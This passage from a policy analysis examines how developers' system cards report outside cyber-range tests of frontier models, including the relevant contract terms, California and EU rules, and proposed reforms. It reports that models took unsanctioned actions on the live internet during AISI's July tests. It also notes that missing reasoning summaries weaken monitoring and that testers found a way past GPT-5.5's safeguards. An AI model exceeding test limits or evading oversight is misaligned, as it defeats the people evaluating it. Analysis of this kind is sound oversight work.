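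The absence of AISI's ranges is hard to explain by saying they had become too easy. The Last Ones was becoming easy by September, but Mythos 5 had finished neither Cooling Tower nor Doing Life in June, so those two ranges could still have shown whether Mythos 5.1 was an improvement. Anthropic also tells readers when it drops one of its own tests for this reason. It retired CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, "due to saturation", but it gives no such explanation for the absence of AISI's ranges.

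The GPT-6 Astra card leaves out less, because OpenAI includes Irregular's results on long attack scenarios and lists the tests it retired. But OpenAI mentions AISI only in a different part of the card, on whether people can monitor the model by reading its reasoning. OpenAI says that AISI could not complete the tests in which Astra acts as an agent, and that it had limited time for this work, but doesn't give a reason for either.

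That part of the card suggests that AISI had at least begun to look at Astra's behaviour in cyber tasks. AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on "long simulated cyber trajectories", meaning records of many steps in a simulated attack. If Astra carried out those attacks itself, there may be unpublished scores. But OpenAI describes all four of AISI's tests as non-agentic, so AISI may have shown Astra records of attacks instead of letting it carry them out.

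AISI also warned that missing summaries could undermine the monitoring it "intends to use during cyber evaluations". This wording suggests that work remained to be done, which is more consistent with interrupted testing than with OpenAI omitting a finished result.

### The testing incidents of July 2026

In the July range test, agents acted on the live internet. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In response, on 28 July, five weeks before the Astra card came out, AISI stopped related cyber tests and disabled internal access to its most capable models.

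According to OpenAI, Irregular reported its own incident to the company the next day and told other labs about related incidents from the same test environment. So the two outside testers that had supplied most of the published attack results stopped some of their work within days of each other.

The testers then changed their set-ups. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It has been building finer network controls into its ranges, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It also added checks that a task can be solved by the intended route, because an error in the instructions had led some agents to conclude that it couldn't be. According to its list of posts, AISI described its recent security changes on 1 October and said work remained. Irregular added safeguards to its test environment.

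The link between the interruption and the missing range results is an inference. Neither AISI's incident report nor OpenAI's account says that the interruption kept a range result out of a card, and neither company gives that reason in its September card. The dates support the inference, as does the disappearance of AISI's results from both companies' cards at the same time. AISI also had a particular reason to be careful with Mythos 5.1, because its predecessor took most of the unsanctioned actions.

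Irregular still had results on Astra for the card of 3 September, which suggests that a pause doesn't always have this effect. AISI may have needed longer because it was changing the ranges, but it hasn't published dates that would confirm this. By 28 September, AISI had at least tested Astra in simulations of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on.

AISI published what went wrong in the 122 runs but not how far the models got on either range. Mythos 5 accounts for 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. The other 44 were by five models that AISI doesn't name in its post. There is a good reason not to publish the scores as ordinary results, since an agent with faulty instructions isn't taking the same test as one with correct instructions. A count of the unaffected runs would still have been useful, particularly for the five unnamed models.

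### A range result three months after release

AISI published a range result for Astra in its 1 December report on Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs, after an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12. AISI ran all the tests with the internet off. It separately monitored the models to keep them within the limits of the test, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

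OpenAI's launch card could not have included a test that AISI had not yet finished. The gap between release and result was much shorter for GPT-6.2 Astra. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that OpenAI released the public version two weeks before AISI's announcement. AISI could have finished some of its attempts by the release date, so publication dates alone can't show whether OpenAI knew the result at launch.

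Running the range takes little time or money by a developer's standards. Help Net Security gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A dozen attempts with the older model would cost roughly $5,000, and a tester could finish them in a few days by running them in parallel. Once the range exists, a tester with a week of access could produce a result before launch, although its staff would need time to review the transcripts.

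Without AISI's result, a company relying on the September card in October could reasonably have thought that good patching and configuration would stop the model. The card's outside evidence on well-protected targets is that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. The two findings don't conflict, because Irregular tested individual software and devices, while AISI tested a network. In December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help.

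Zero Energy was easier than AISI had intended. An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services from the start, so they didn't have to compromise the outward-facing machines first. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they didn't work well with the range's virtual machines. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. The perfect scores therefore apply to an attacker who already has a good position inside a network with no active defenders. AISI plans a version with two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

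OpenAI could add the result to the Astra card with a dated note. It revised the card on three dates in September, correcting scores on a health test and adding appendices for related products.

Other results may be missing from the public record. AISI says it has built "a series of harder ranges" since April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The ones with published results are Doing Life, which appeared in Anthropic's June card, and Zero Energy. If the series contains others, outsiders don't know which models have attempted them.

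### Kimi K3 and other open-weight models

Public testers can publish range results without a developer's card. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their own assessment on 23 July, one week after the model's release. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July, which would let anyone download and run it.

CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts within the usual 100 million tokens. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. If the completed attempt counts as 32 steps, the other nine averaged about 15. The institutes judged Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the leading models. The best model finished 7 of 10 attempts, and by Fisher's test a gap that large would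 arise by chance only about 2% of the time, which supports the institutes' judgment even with only ten attempts per model.

The assessment includes most of what a reader needs to interpret the result: the range, the number of attempts, the average steps, the token limit and the expert time of 20 hours. The institutes also list the missing defences, the lack of any penalty for alarms, the initial network access and the planted attack route. That is more than either developer printed about The Last Ones in April. The institutes add that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

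The testers' conclusions about Kimi K3's overall cyber skill are weaker because they ran only a selection of tests, due to how the model was hosted, and based the overall score on ExploitBench alone. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the final stage of running its own code on the target. The leading models reached that stage on an average of 20 of 41 tasks.

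The institutes also say that four "publicly released closed-weight models" had already finished The Last Ones, but don't name them. (A closed-weight model is one that users can reach only through its developer.) Four closed-weight models were known to have finished it by then: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The institutes may have used "publicly released" loosely. If they meant it strictly, at least one other model had finished the range, and its result may be missing from the cards.

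Earlier that month, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported range results for two other open-weight models. GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI estimated that a full attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes a chart in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly complete the range, so the best closed models were still well ahead.

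Outside testers' results are especially important for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw the model or monitor its use once people have downloaded it, and users can often remove its refusal training. The NCSC expects open models to reach Astra's level of cyber skill during 2027. If a tester waited for each developer to publish a card, defenders could lose much of their time to prepare.

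### Google, xAI and Meta

AISI has published range results mainly for Anthropic and OpenAI models. Those two companies made all nine models in its April comparison. AISI's list of posts up to late October includes no cyber evaluation with a Google, xAI or Meta model in its title or summary, although AISI expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

The few outside results on long attacks by these companies' models come from Irregular, such as the 0% scores for Google and Meta that Epoch AI collected. CAISI has testing agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI but hasn't published most of its evaluations. Outsiders often can't tell whether a tester ran a range on these developers' models and kept the score private, or never ran one. They could tell if each institute published a list of the models it had tested and the ranges it used for each, which wouldn't reveal any scores.

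## Who decides the wording and what the law requires

The developer decides what goes into its card, but the tester also shapes the text by drafting the findings and holding back details, such as the solution to a cyber range. Either side can withhold information for security or commercial reasons. Readers see only the final text, so published contract terms are the best evidence of who decides the final wording.

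### What testers have agreed to

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. One clause lets an assessor publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI approves the text in writing. It treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with anything the assessor produced by using them. Another excerpt exempts results obtained with publicly released model versions and ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

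The exemption is narrower than it looks for cyber tests, because testers often use an early checkpoint or one with reduced refusals, and the developer may never release either to the public. Under these terms, an assessor would still need approval to publish results from those versions after launch. One excerpt also makes the agreement's terms confidential, so a tester that explained what a developer was entitled to change might break its contract.

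METR has been unusually open about how such a review works. In a footnote to its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR describes an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report for confidential material but not judge its conclusions about risk. METR didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max opened with the same notice about OpenAI's approval.

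In an online comment, METR's Lucas Sato listed three things that METR had redacted from its report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato said that none of these redactions affected the conclusions. He also agreed that METR should have specified which version of GPT-5 it tested, and noted that OpenAI's card was clearer on this point.

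None of these accounts describes a negotiation over the wording of a summary, but OpenAI has published a record of a similar exchange about methods. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, it asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the harm a malicious user could do by retraining the model. After the review, which took several weeks, OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A developer could publish the same kind of record for a disputed range summary.

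The excerpts don't show what AISI and CAISI may publish, because OpenAI mentions its work with the two government institutes separately and gives no terms for it. In practice, AISI seems to have considerable freedom. A week after the GPT-5.5 card came out, AISI published a higher success rate than the card did, and in July it published cheating rates for models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. If AISI needed OpenAI's approval to publish those texts, OpenAI didn't use that power to make AISI's figures match its own.

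The developer has more control over its own card. OpenAI wrote in its answers to the Future of Life Institute that it reports testers' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

### What shared wording can show

The April cards from Anthropic and OpenAI both include a caveat about a "weak security posture", and 20 consecutive words of it are identical except for the spelling of "defences". Other passages have the same content in both cards, in slightly different words.

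| Subject | Anthropic, 7 April | OpenAI, 23 April |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in the ranges | Outdated software, configuration errors, reused credentials | Unpatched software, misconfigurations, credential reuse |
| Route of the attack | Linked exploits across different hosts and network segments | A sequential exploit chain across multiple hosts and network segments |
| Limits of the ranges | They "lack many features often present in real-world environments" | They "omit many features often present in real-world environments" |

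AISI most likely sent each company a summary based on the same text, since two companies are unlikely to write the same 20 words by chance. OpenAI credits the judgement to AISI and includes facts that Anthropic left out, such as the model's starting access to the network, which makes it less likely that OpenAI copied from Anthropic's card. Anthropic could not have copied AISI's post on Mythos Preview, which came out after the card. AISI also used the phrase "weak security posture" in its April post.

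Without AISI's original drafts, we can't tell from the shared wording who made the changes that matter. The verb is "indicates" in Anthropic's card and "may indicate" in OpenAI's. A company could have edited it, or AISI could have chosen a weaker verb for GPT-5.5 because that model finished the range less often than Mythos Preview. The condition about starting access appears only in OpenAI's card. Anthropic may have cut it, or AISI may have added it to its standard text in the 16 days between the two cards.

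The two cards are also weaker evidence than they appear because they share a source. A caveat that appears in both is probably AISI's opinion repeated, rather than a conclusion each developer reached independently.

Shared wording can also come from the developer. For example, Irregular's finding on GPT-5.5 is worded like OpenAI's High threshold. Irregular may have been answering a question from OpenAI, or OpenAI may have restated Irregular's view in its own terms.

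### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and a system card can serve as this report. It must include summaries of:

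- the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework
- the results of those assessments
- "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved"
- other steps the developer took to follow the framework.

The act doesn't require outside testing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says developers must disclose the involvement of third-party evaluators, "if any". Developers must also describe in their frameworks how they use third parties, but the act doesn't require them to name a tester, give a success rate, repeat a caveat or print the tester's own words. Anthropic's mention of unnamed "external partners" in its April card would probably be enough on this point.

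A developer might have to summarise the results of a range test if it used the test to assess catastrophic risk. But the act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could reasonably argue that a break-in on 20 undefended machines is little evidence about harm on that scale.

Another part of the act protects readers more by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. The ban would be hard to use against a developer that called a range "solved" when 3 of 10 attempts succeeded, because the claim is true and makes the model look more dangerous. It would fit better if a developer cited a failed range as evidence of safety when it knew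 that a later attempt had succeeded.

The act also lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This rule probably doesn't apply to most omissions from a summary, because a developer doesn't redact a success rate if it never wrote that rate into its card.

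### What the EU code requires

The EU requires much more, but most of the detail goes to a regulator, not the public. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the legal duties began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later.

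Signatories to the code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) commit to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks. Large-scale cyber attacks are one of four risks that every signatory must consider. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or safer. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests.

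The signatory then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, normally by the time the model goes on the market. It must include:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, with an explanation of how the tests worked, how the evaluators scored them and how they drew out the model's abilities
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
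- whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision to release the model
- any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

The code doesn't mention success rates, but reporting "all results" of a range test would be hard without them. If a tester made ten attempts and each sample covered one attempt, the AI Office could read half of the attempts.

The public is entitled to much less. Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary need only include "high-level descriptions" of the results, and signatories can remove sensitive commercial information.

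| Does the text require it? | California, public report | EU, report to the AI Office | EU, public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates | No | Not by name, but "all results" should cover them | No |
| Caveats | Not by name, but misleading statements are illegal | Partly, through the description of test conditions | No |
| The tester's own words | No | Yes, if a report is available and confidentiality allows | No |

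When outsiders study a model after its release, the code also bars the company from delaying or blocking publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The rules on evaluation before release contain no such limit, so contracts still determine when the testers whose results appear in launch cards can publish.

Signatories must update a Model Report if they have reason to think that something has seriously undermined their case for the model's safety. One example in the code is a material change in the model's capabilities, which could include a newer checkpoint completing a cyber range that the old one failed. The AI Office would receive the full update with a dated list of changes, while the public would get a summary at most.

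### Proposals for better summaries

The most complete reform would be to publish each tester's full report, except for dangerous details. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this kind of full transparency ideal, but says the code's public summaries are still a significant improvement on current practice.

The risk of helping attackers depends on what the report contains. The number of attempts, the average steps and the token budget would hardly help anyone break into a company, and AISI already publishes them. Transcripts are riskier because they would show how the model linked its exploits. Developers could also train new models on them, which would make later tests on the same range unreliable.

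Details about the test setup can be sensitive too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how AISI's experts found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards, then built a custom program that reused it throughout a long interaction. An attacker could copy that program if AISI published it. Somebody has to decide what to remove, and if the developer decides, it gets another chance to cut findings it dislikes.

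Independent auditors could see the confidential report and check the card against it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law doesn't include this requirement. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without strong outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents developers, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate".

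Audits would cost money and give more people access to sensitive material. An annual audit would also come too late for readers who rely on a card in launch week, although the prospect of one might make developers more careful.

A third reform would let the tester approve the developer's summary, the reverse of the arrangement in OpenAI's contracts. Neither the California act nor the EU code gives testers this right. If AISI had held it, it could have insisted that Anthropic's April card include the condition about starting access. But a tester could delay a launch by withholding approval, and readers might mistake approval of the summary for approval of the model, which would be awkward for a government institute. A developer could also avoid a dispute by leaving the result out, and a company like Irregular might hesitate to refuse a customer. Printing a short, unedited statement from the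 tester would avoid some of these problems. Anthropic came close to this in June, when it quoted AISI at length.

The fourth proposal is a standard template. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state what claim the test supports, what the tasks involve and which version of the system the evaluators tested. It also recommends that they give the budget, including attempts, tokens and the expected cost per success where it applies, and describe how the evaluators checked for problems such as refusals and cheating.

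OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 card, published five weeks earlier, meets part of this standard. It gives the number of attempts and the token budget for AISI's range, but doesn't identify the checkpoint or mention any check for cheating. The playbook is advice for evaluation reports, not system cards, so even if a tester followed it completely, the developer could still reduce the result to one sentence. The playbook also makes all these details subject to security and confidentiality.

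Government guidance also leaves out how a developer should summarise an outside evaluation. In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes published a best-practice document for third-party evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). It covers how to choose, design, run and debug an evaluation, but has no section on summaries by developers. ISED, a Canadian government department, asks evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to explain the purpose of a test and the kind of user it represents, such as a typical customer or a malicious one. For a range test with reduced refusals, readers would then know that the result applies to an attacker who has got past the safeguards.

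A template takes time to fill in during a short testing window, and it can become outdated. For example, the average number of steps is no longer informative once a model finishes every attempt. A template that also fixed the test conditions would make models easier to compare but could understate what some can do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on long cyber tasks when the agent program condenses earlier work to keep the important context, so a standard setup without that feature would give it a lower score.

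These drawbacks are small if the template covers only a few facts about each result. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic could have written "3 of 10 attempts, 22 of 32 steps on average, 100 million tokens, starting inside an undefended network". Attackers would have learned nothing from that line that AISI didn't publish itself within a week.
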